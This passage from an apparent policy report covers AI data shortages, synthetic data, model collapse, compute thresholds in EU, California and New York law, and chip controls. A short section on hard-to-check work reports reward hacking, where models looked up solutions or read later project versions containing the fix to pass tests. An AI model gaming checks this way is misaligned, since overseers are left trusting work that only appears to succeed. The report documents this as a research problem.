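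Roberts and colleagues removed most of that doubt by training the rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the new model. Models that also learned from its rewrites beat the best run on the original text alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. Both studies used models hundreds of times smaller than frontier models, but they are good evidence that compute can ease a shortage in the quantity of data.

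Rewriting does much less for coverage. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million parameters, trained only on SYNTH, came within 4.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones. The SYNTH model trained on far fewer tokens, but it did clearly worse on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web. In a separate comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.03, well below the best web collection.

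### Making many attempts and keeping the good ones

A model can also produce work better than its average, provided there is a way to tell good work from bad. The developer takes a problem with a checkable answer, has the model attempt it many times, and trains the model on the attempts that pass the check. The improved model then succeeds more often and can move on to harder problems.

If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, it needs 1/p attempts, on average, for each correct solution. That is 2 attempts if p is 50%, 50 if it is 2%, and 10,000 if it is 0.01%. A developer with more compute can run more attempts and so get more correct examples, and each example takes less compute as the model improves. If p is zero, no amount of compute produces a correct example. This is why Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers still need large numbers of human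 examples in each field, to give the model some initial chance of success.

Checking a model's answers accurately matters as much as having the compute to generate them. If the model is right with probability p, and the check accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct is p/(p + f(1 − p)). With f at 5%, that is about 95% when the model succeeds half the time, but only 29% when it succeeds 2% of the time. An imperfect check therefore does little harm on easy problems but can leave mostly wrong answers in the data on hard ones, where a frontier model has the most to learn. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data substantially outperformed unchecked data and sometimes a full human-written dataset.

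### Practising in environments

Reinforcement learning trains a model by comparing its successful and failed attempts at the same task. The environment might be a working copy of a travel website, and the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city. Developers told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Once the success rate reaches around 70%, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. Successful attempts can also serve as worked examples in later training.

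Compute can help build the tasks too. SemiAnalysis describes a pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on GitHub, the main public archive of software. Filters keep changes that the project accepted and that fixed a well-described problem. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program runs the project's tests before and after the change. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. This yielded 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes. Another method has a model introduce bugs into a working project and keeps those that break an existing test.

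People wrote the original programs and tests, so compute here multiplies existing human work. SemiAnalysis believes companies are buying defunct start-ups just to get their private code. So even in coding, the field best suited to automatic checks, a developer may still want data that others hold.

### Work that is hard to check

A program that passes its tests may still be badly designed. Some models also find ways around the tests, a problem called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up the solution or read a later version of the project that contained the fix. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) mentions a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders had accepted on one benchmark.

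Outside software, checks are usually worse, because experts may disagree or the result may not be clear for years, as with a business plan. People can grade such work, but not at the scale of reinforcement learning. If an expert took ten minutes to grade a contract, grading 1,000 attempts at one task would take about 167 hours. Developers therefore have a model grade the work using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. They pay experts to write the rubrics, so expert judgement becomes the scarce data.

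*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that when an organisation selects synthetic data by comparing it with its own limited records, it discards unusual but valid material, and the data becomes less varied with each round. A hospital that kept only generated cases resembling its own patients could lose rare diseases from its data.

These limits in law and medicine need not be permanent. Models are getting better at grading, and some companies already have them write rubrics. For now, the quality of the check limits what compute can do in these fields, because more attempts cannot fix a check that rewards the wrong thing.

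### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known warning about synthetic data. It describes "model collapse", in which successive models, each trained on the output of the one before, gradually lose information about the original data.

When models are trained on text written by other models, rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages, even a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly has a 37% chance of omitting it from 1,000 new passages. If it does, a successor trained only on those passages cannot learn the fact.

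To test the effect of training models on generated text, researchers fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation, and they repeated the process. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, while training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

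Developers rarely throw away their human text, however. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only on the previous generation's output with models trained on that output plus all earlier data. For language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, the error rose from generation to generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well synthetic text can replace human writing. With image models, adding the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

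They also explained the difference mathematically, using simple linear models. With replacement, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the new data in generation i make up only 1/i of the total, and the error they add is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) replied that mixing does not generally cure the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Its analysis, also of simplified models, fixed the total amount of data, so every synthetic example replaced a real one. The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* examined whether a mixture is worse than the same amount of real data. *Position* (2025) adds that keeping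 a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent runaway error. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists findings that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

For a developer that has used up the available human text, the useful comparison is between adding synthetic text and repeating the human text it already has. The experiments by Yu and Xiong and by Roberts and colleagues favour synthetic text. Shumailov's team identifies a lasting concern, however, that model-written pages are spreading across the web and developers cannot reliably distinguish them from human-written ones. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages from before 2023 as their human text for this reason.

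### How much synthetic text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text on its own was no better than web text. Textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did notably worse on their own, and the researchers saw the pattern that the collapse papers had predicted. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain from rewriting may come from cleaning. The researchers also tested only one generation of synthetic data.

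Estimates of the best share differ. Kang and colleagues found about 30%, and Roberts and colleagues found 32% for general text at a budget of 10^22 FLOP, up from under 10% at 3 × 10^18. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results at 60% to 80%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured performance. The lower figures are based on how well models predict varied human text, and the higher one is based on test scores, which favor models trained on text in the form of questions and answers.

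For mathematics and code, Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten data rose to 100% at larger budgets. The model that did the rewriting had been trained on specialised mathematics and code collections that the new model never saw, so the rewrites probably passed on some of that knowledge. This is close to distillation, and it works only for a developer that can use a model already trained on the missing data. Such a model may not exist at the frontier.

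In the experiment where human text was plentiful and compute was the limit, the new model also beat its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources of text, using about a tenth as much training compute. On average it was slightly worse (0.983 against 0.972 on a measure where lower is better). A model can therefore outperform its rewriter on some kinds of text, but nobody has shown publicly that this continues over many generations at frontier scale.

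### Can AI research get around the shortage?

Forethought thinks that, in the longer run, AI systems that do AI research could remove the need for so much data. It expects data shortages to slow, but not stop, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fairly fixed stock of chips.

The argument starts with the difference between a trained model and a learning method. A network trained on chess is bad at the board game Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training game-playing programs, can train a network to master either game. If automated researchers found a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, workers at other companies could quickly supply the remaining examples. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation, recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, would produce about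 300 years of experience. Developing the method would not require ever more data, because researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

Forethought accepts that two things would slow the process. First, people can improve data up to the level of the best human experts by finding and recording their work, but AI has to construct any better examples itself, which takes compute. Second, models would have to learn new research techniques without the millions of human-written explanations that helped them learn the old ones.

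It predicts that these handicaps will be about the same at every step. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends heavily on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each step, multiplying the times by 1.5, then 3, then 6, every improvement would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if each new technique were further from anything people have written about.

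The other weak point is the learning method. Humans show that learning from few examples is possible, but automated researchers may not find a way to do it soon. Forethought is unsure how much more efficiently language models use data than they once did, and whether training from scratch will ever match humans. In the experiment on collections and recipes from 2019 to 2025, better text saved more compute than better recipes, which also suggests that much of the past progress came from better data. Forethought's forecast extends that progress into a period when better data may be harder to find.

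Reed argues that AI companies will not get general ability from research inside a data centre, because models become good at what they practise. For most occupations, the web contains descriptions of the work but no record of it. Training on these descriptions is like teaching chess from commentary without any games. Programming is an exception because the web contains the code itself. Reed also argues that better learning methods do not help if the relevant examples don't exist.

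Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Researchers who do not understand a job cannot tell whether a simulated version rewards the right things. Some information also does not exist until somebody acts, such as whether customers want a product that a company has not yet offered them. Models would therefore have to gain many abilities through use in the economy, which would give the companies and governments that hold useful records more power than they realise.

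This argument is persuasive about specific knowledge, such as a company's customers or procedures, but weaker as a claim about how many examples a model needs. Part of Reed's evidence that reinforcement learning transfers poorly between tasks is that AI companies have not shown otherwise, but they publish little of what they know. People also start jobs they have never practised and become competent in months, so a model that learned equally well would need only modest access to the workplace. Reed replies that researchers could not develop a method for learning that well without a varied supply of real problems. Reed says evolution had a wide range of problems to work with, while Forethought says evolution shaped human learning for hunting and the result transferred to physics and accounting.

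They agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both think AI companies lack records of most kinds of work, and Forethought also expects models to need workplace data before they can do most jobs. It sees a real possibility that companies will refuse to share their data, and it concedes that poor transfer from reinforcement learning could significantly delay the automation of AI research. They mainly disagree about whether collecting enough data takes months or many years. A useful test would be to develop a learning method on some digital tasks and count how many examples it needs to learn quite different ones, such as using specialist accounting software. If the number approached what a new employee needs, Forethought's view would become much more plausible.

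### Three cases

How a data shortage affects regulation depends on which of three cases holds. In the text-limited case, human text runs short and nothing replaces it. In the synthetic-data case, human text runs short but models can generate good substitutes using compute. In the private-data case, the scarce data is interaction data (records of people using AI systems and other software), business records and expert work, all of which public sources lack.

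| Case | What more compute can do | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Text-limited | Train a larger model on the same text, with shrinking gains | At frontier scale, rewritten text adds no more than another pass over the originals, and practice on checkable tasks stops helping |
| Synthetic-data | Write, check and practise on new data | With the same human text, extra compute spent on generating data keeps improving results on new tests that people have written |
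| Private-data | Multiply the examples a developer already holds, but not supply the missing kind | Developers with similar compute and public text differ widely in a field, and the gap closes after one gets the relevant records |

The best test for the synthetic-data case is to compare two large training runs with the same total compute and human text, one of which spends part of its compute on generating data. Developers can make this comparison, but outsiders would need access to the results. A rising share of synthetic text in training sets is weaker evidence, since developers may be adding it only because it is cheap. To support the private-data case, the gap has to close after a developer buys data or partners with its owner, not just after a larger general run.

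Different cases can hold in different fields. Current evidence fits the synthetic-data case best in mathematics and much of programming, where automatic checks are good. The evidence also favors that case for general English text, although the direct comparisons with repetition involve small models. Professional work without reliable checks looks more like the private-data case. The text-limited case is most plausible for languages with little written material, because translation and rewriting can add sentences in a language but not local knowledge that nobody has written down.

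A field can also move from one case to another. *It's All Training* reports an experiment in which its method produced a telecommunications model that did significantly better on tests in that field. A company could use the same method to turn a modest private collection of data into a much larger training set. Compute would then be valuable again, but only to a developer that already had the collection.

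## Adjusting compute thresholds

Large training runs now often include text that another model wrote, so a law based on training compute has to specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. European and American laws differ on this. A shortage of data also makes training compute a less reliable sign of what a model can do, because developers with equal compute may have very unequal data.

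### The thresholds in force

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The model then counts as having systemic risk, meaning it could seriously affect the EU market, public health or security. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

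The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer then has lighter duties, which cover documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content.

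A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Every developer above it must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

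The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million test, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

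The Biden administration's executive order on AI also had a compute threshold, but Epoch AI describes it as defunct. More recent federal initiatives rely on tests of a model's abilities or on the size of the company.

### What each law counts

The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, with some listed exceptions. The California and New York laws cover the subject in one sentence, which includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

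| Use of compute | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts, including repeated passes over the same data | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer throws away | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
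| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples because a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 needed all 100 to find them. It leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer might therefore get around the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, so that the compute used to produce it no longer counts. Its rivals could then use the data too.

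Under the two American laws, whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold depends on when a model writes the data. Compute used to write attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts. Neither law makes clear whether compute counts if a separate model used it to write similar material before pretraining. Both laws introduce the list of counted compute with "shall include", so a regulator could argue that the list is open-ended. A developer could reply that the legislature would have named such a large item if it had meant to cover it.

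The Commission does not count compute used for experiments that improve a model only through lessons that humans learn. This exception may also become harder to apply if AI systems run the experiments and apply the results themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 15 trillion tokens, each used once. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the run uses about 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nine times the European threshold but just under the American one.

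Suppose a teacher model of the same size wrote all 15 trillion tokens. Generating them takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because the teacher makes predictions without the learning step. That adds 2 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26. The model exceeds the American threshold only if the total includes the compute used to generate its training data.

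The size of the teacher and the amount of waste make a large difference:

| Who wrote the 15 trillion tokens | Compute for writing | Total with training |
|---|---|---|
| People | None | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A teacher with 10^11 parameters | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| A teacher with 10^12 parameters | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| The same teacher, with one token in ten kept | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^26 |

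If small models can rewrite text well enough, as Niklaus and colleagues found in their experiments, counting the compute used to generate synthetic data hardly changes the total. It matters when the teacher model is large or the developer keeps only a small share of its output. Developers often keep only a small share for hard problems with checkable answers, because the model fails most of its attempts. Microsoft's phi-4 falls between these cases. Epoch AI says that generating its synthetic data took compute equal to about 25% of its pretraining budget, and calls this a relatively extreme example.

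When the teacher is another company's closed model, the developer buying its answers usually does not know how many parameters the model has. If the number could be anywhere from 10^11 to 10^13, the compute used to generate the tokens could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, which the developer could not guarantee.

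A smaller model, with 300 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, shows the effect in Europe. Training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a teacher of the same size uses 3 × 10^24 to generate the tokens, so the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the European threshold. If the developer makes the tokens public, the count falls to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, though the model is the same. The permitted 30% error alone could move this model across the threshold.

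### How a shortage of data distorts the count

Every extra pass over the same text adds to the compute count. One of the models the European Commission used to set the 10^23 FLOP threshold has 2.6 billion parameters and went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which comes to about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 75% rate used earlier as an illustration, all 164 passes would be worth about 4 passes over new text, which would take only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The Commission does not comment on the repetition, but it describes the models on its list as widely used, so the repetition evidently did not ruin this one. Still, the compute count does not reflect how little distinct text the model was trained on.

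This error would grow slowly at the frontier. A trillion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP for one pass and 1.2 × 10^26 for two. Chai and Xiong found that a second pass helps nearly as much as new text, so a developer that crosses the American threshold with a second pass has probably built a better model. Ten passes would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the last few might add almost nothing. A developer that uses its spare compute to train a bigger model on the same text also raises the FLOP count faster than the model improves.

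Good data causes the opposite error. If the 12-fold gain from better text collections since 2019 held for large runs, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP on the newest collection would match one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the oldest, but only the second would exceed the American threshold. The gain at the frontier may be much smaller.

Expert data can leave a wider gap in what compute thresholds cover. The database model SkyRL-SQL was trained in a $360 run, which is too small for any plausible threshold to cover. That model is harmless, but developers could use the same method to train a model that finds security flaws in software.

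The type of data shortage determines which error to expect from a compute threshold. In the text-limited case, the threshold covers more and more models whose extra compute has added little ability. In the private-data case, it misses models whose ability comes from records or expert work that few others have. In the synthetic-data case, compute still tracks ability fairly well, as long as the law counts the compute used to generate the data.

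### Epoch AI's objections

In 2025, Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind argued that compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, even without a data shortage. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably meant a better model. They raised three objections to relying on total training compute now.

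Some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% against 50% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. However, o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o, and it also spent longer reasoning about each answer. A cleaner example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

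Reasoning training started from a tiny base, so a developer near a compute threshold could gain a lot of ability while adding little to its compute count. But Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it soon becomes a large part of total training compute, and the count starts to reflect these gains again. The gap between counted compute and ability is widest just after someone discovers a better way to use compute.

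Another objection is that much of the compute behind a model is used outside its training run. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distillation from a larger one called Behemoth. Behemoth's compute shaped what the smaller models learned but was not part of their training runs. Reward models and environments that models help build raise the same problem. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models generate environments, including the tools, tasks and grading rubrics.

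Finally, tools can make a finished model far more capable with no extra training compute. A coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets a model use files and outside software. This objection applies equally to any rule that assesses a model on its own, including some of the alternatives to compute thresholds.

Research compute also makes thresholds harder to adjust. Epoch AI has estimated that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other work, including runs that never became products. A developer short of data would have reason to devote an even larger share to experiments, testing more mixtures of text and more ways to generate it. The model could then improve without a larger final run.

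### Shrinking returns to compute

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with modest budgets will gradually catch up with the richest ones, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. If so, a compute threshold that covers only the leaders' models will miss a growing number of models that are nearly as good.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold compute lead lowers loss by less as both developers scale up, and this benefit shrinks faster when text is scarce. In the earlier example, which began at 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a developer with ten times a rival's compute, and text to match, had a loss 0.020 lower. After both increased their compute tenfold, the gap was only 0.013. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the gap fell from 0.016 to 0.007.

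This argument is fairly strong for pretraining on public text, which every developer can get, but weaker for frontier models as a whole, since the formula does not describe reinforcement learning or training on private records. The richest developers can use their lead to generate data and buy expert tasks, so they may stay ahead in the fields that matter most for safety.

### The case for a rough first filter

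Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. They advise against using compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Epoch AI agrees on these points, and expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

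The defence works much better when a filter catches an unremarkable model than when it misses a dangerous one, because the closer look will clear the first after some paperwork but never happens for the second. A filter is therefore a reasonable tool in the text-limited case, where the main risk is catching too many models, and a weak one in the private-data case.

In principle, EU law can correct both errors. A developer whose model passed 10^25 FLOP by repeating training data can submit benchmark results to show that it is not among the most advanced. The European Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the number of training examples and how they selected the data, so it can consider this information in its decision. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a strong model below the threshold as having systemic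 risk, but only if someone first notices the model.

SB 53 grants no such power over individual models. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may someday pose a significant risk, and left that risk to future legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

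### How the proposed repairs compare

Policymakers have four main ways to improve a compute threshold: count more compute toward it, raise or lower it, test what models can do, or consider the size of the company. A fifth option, using the size or type of the dataset, depends on what developers disclose about their training data.

The results differ across three hypothetical developers. A large company that spends $3 billion a year on research trains a trillion-parameter model for 20 passes over 1.5 trillion old tokens, using 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and its model is well behind the best. A mid-sized company that spends $300 million a year trains the model in the worked example on 15 trillion tokens bought from another developer's model, and its model comes close to the best. A small firm that spends $20 million a year uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a unique collection of expert hacking tasks to train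 a model that is excellent at cyberattacks and poor at everything else.

| Trigger | Large company, old text | Mid-sized company, bought text | Small firm, expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training run above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| All development compute above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
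| High score on a cyber test | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered, if someone tests it |
| Research spending above $500 million a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Counting all development compute

The broadest version of this adjustment would count the compute used to generate data, train teacher and reward models, and run experiments. In the worked example, if the teacher took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, including it would raise the student's total from 1.2 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

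The main difficulty with counting all development compute is the accounting. One experiment may inform five later models, and the developer would have to choose how to divide its compute among them. If final runs typically use a third of development compute, counting all of it has much the same effect as cutting the threshold to a third. But that share differs between companies, and it is easier to manipulate than the size of a single run.

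If the teacher's training counted, any student of a frontier model would inherit the frontier model's total, even one that a university group trained over a weekend. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's act covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause. A similar clause would be a sensible way to cover the mid-sized company in the table, provided regulators could find out where its training data came from.

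Even a complete count would treat all operations as equal, although Epoch AI objects that some forms of training are worth far more per operation, and nobody has reliable weights to correct for this. It would also miss the small firm, whose advantage did not come from compute. Counting private synthetic data, as the EU does, is a narrower step that brings most of the benefit in the synthetic-data case for much less work.

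### Moving the number

Changing the compute threshold is the easiest fix for legislators. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, while California's legislature would have to amend its definition.

The pressure so far has been to raise compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed them by the end of 2028. Its middle estimates are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, up from about 30 and 2 in April 2025. The 90% ranges are wide, from 103 to 306 and from 45 to 148. The paper projects that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 30% to 40% of this compute will go to training models that developers release, divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023.

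Regulators may oversee fewer models than these forecasts, because some developers will release their models only outside Europe and the AI Act may not cover every image or video model. The number could instead be higher, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database, which leaves synthetic data generation out of its compute estimates, while the Commission includes it. A lasting shortage of text could also break the pattern that the forecast extends, if developers shift compute from larger training runs to generating data.

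A regulator with capacity for 30 models could not give 165 the same attention. Raising the threshold would reduce the number, but it would also exempt more models that perform well with little compute. Lowering it to cover those models would also cover many ordinary ones. In the table, lowering the threshold tenfold covers the mid-sized company but still misses the small firm.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of new models covered each year fairly stable, at a middle estimate of 14 to 16. But developers keep the size of their runs secret, so a company might not know whether the law applied to it. Scarce data would also make the threshold easier to distort. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. A developer that then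 used 10^28 FLOP on many passes over old text would raise it to 10^27 and exempt most of its rivals, even though their models might be better.

Epoch AI has a more basic objection to changing the compute threshold. A new threshold would correct for steady progress in pretraining, but developers are changing the whole training process, so any fixed threshold will measure something different each year.

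### Testing what models can do

A trigger based on capabilities applies whether compute or data made the model strong. It is therefore the best fit for the private-data case and the only trigger in the table that covers the small firm. EU law already includes this idea. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it uses the compute threshold only to presume that a model has them.

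The United States federal government has gone further with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register (2026) in June. The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an effort to speed up AI innovation while improving security, and gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the definition.

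Unlike public tests, classified tests keep developers from training on the questions, but outsiders cannot check them. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, pointed out that the order does not explain which factors will decide whether a model qualifies, or how much the government will publish. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August. An unpublished rule gives developers little help in planning, though a government may have good reason not to reveal exactly which cyber skills worry it.

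Testing also takes more resources than counting compute, including skilled staff, secure facilities and time with each model. The results go out of date when the developer updates the model or connects it to better tools. Given Epoch AI's point about tools, the same model might pass the test on its own and fail it when it can run code. The testers have to decide which tools to allow, and people outside may find better ones later.

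Capability tests also have a timing problem, because a regulator can estimate compute before training but can only test a model that exists. By then, a developer may already be using it internally, or someone may have stolen it. Tests of partly trained models would help, but a late stage of reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities quickly.

The tests also cover only what their designers thought to include. A cyber test would miss a model that is good at designing pathogens, which is the kind of specialised ability a rare private dataset might produce. And no agency can test every model, so it still needs a filter to select candidates. The small firm is covered only if it volunteers, if a customer or employee raises the alarm, or if the law requires it to test for dangerous abilities whenever it trains on dangerous material.

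### Looking at the company

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the United States House of Representatives, would apply to companies instead of models. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 says it covers "large frontier developers", which have substantial revenue and spending on AI development. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the duties would depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

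Research spending is an attractive measure when it is unclear which input is scarce. It could include spending on chips, researchers, expert tasks and purchased data, so a company that moved its budget from compute to data would stay covered. A company can also calculate it from its ordinary accounts, without estimating FLOP for every model. The duties would extend to models that the company uses internally and never releases, and to experiments that the count of training compute leaves out.

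Much depends on the definition, because a company could book data purchases as an ordinary business expense or have a partner pay for them. Auditors can deal with some of this, and the California and New York laws already count affiliates' revenue. Regulators would have less success with foreign companies that publish no accounts. Large companies that do mostly harmless research would also have to comply, as the large company in the table shows.

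Revenue is a poorer measure than research spending, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. The first version of New York's RAISE Act counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but an amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change made it easier to comply with both New York's and California's laws, although a start-up with large investments and little revenue now has only the lighter duties.

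California and New York also apply their heavier duties only to developers that have both a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million. Because developers must meet both conditions, the revenue test can only narrow coverage. To cover companies that do well with little compute, lawmakers would have to apply the duties to developers that meet either condition, and would probably need to exempt large companies that do little AI work.

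A spending test would still miss small firms, whose research budgets are far below any sensible threshold for general rules, and companies that collect valuable data as a by-product of their business. An AI company, for example, can record conversations with users at almost no cost, so its models could improve a great deal without a matching rise in compute or research spending.

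## Restricting chips and the copying of model outputs

Compute thresholds bind only developers that a regulator can reach. To hold back developers in China, the United States has relied mainly on limiting the supply of advanced chips, assuming that a developer short of chips cannot train the best models. A shortage of data would put that assumption in doubt and make the best models' answers, which paying customers can collect, more valuable as training data.

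### Where chip controls stand

The Biden administration began requiring licences in 2022 for exports of certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Trump administration later relaxed the policy for some chips, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to review licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

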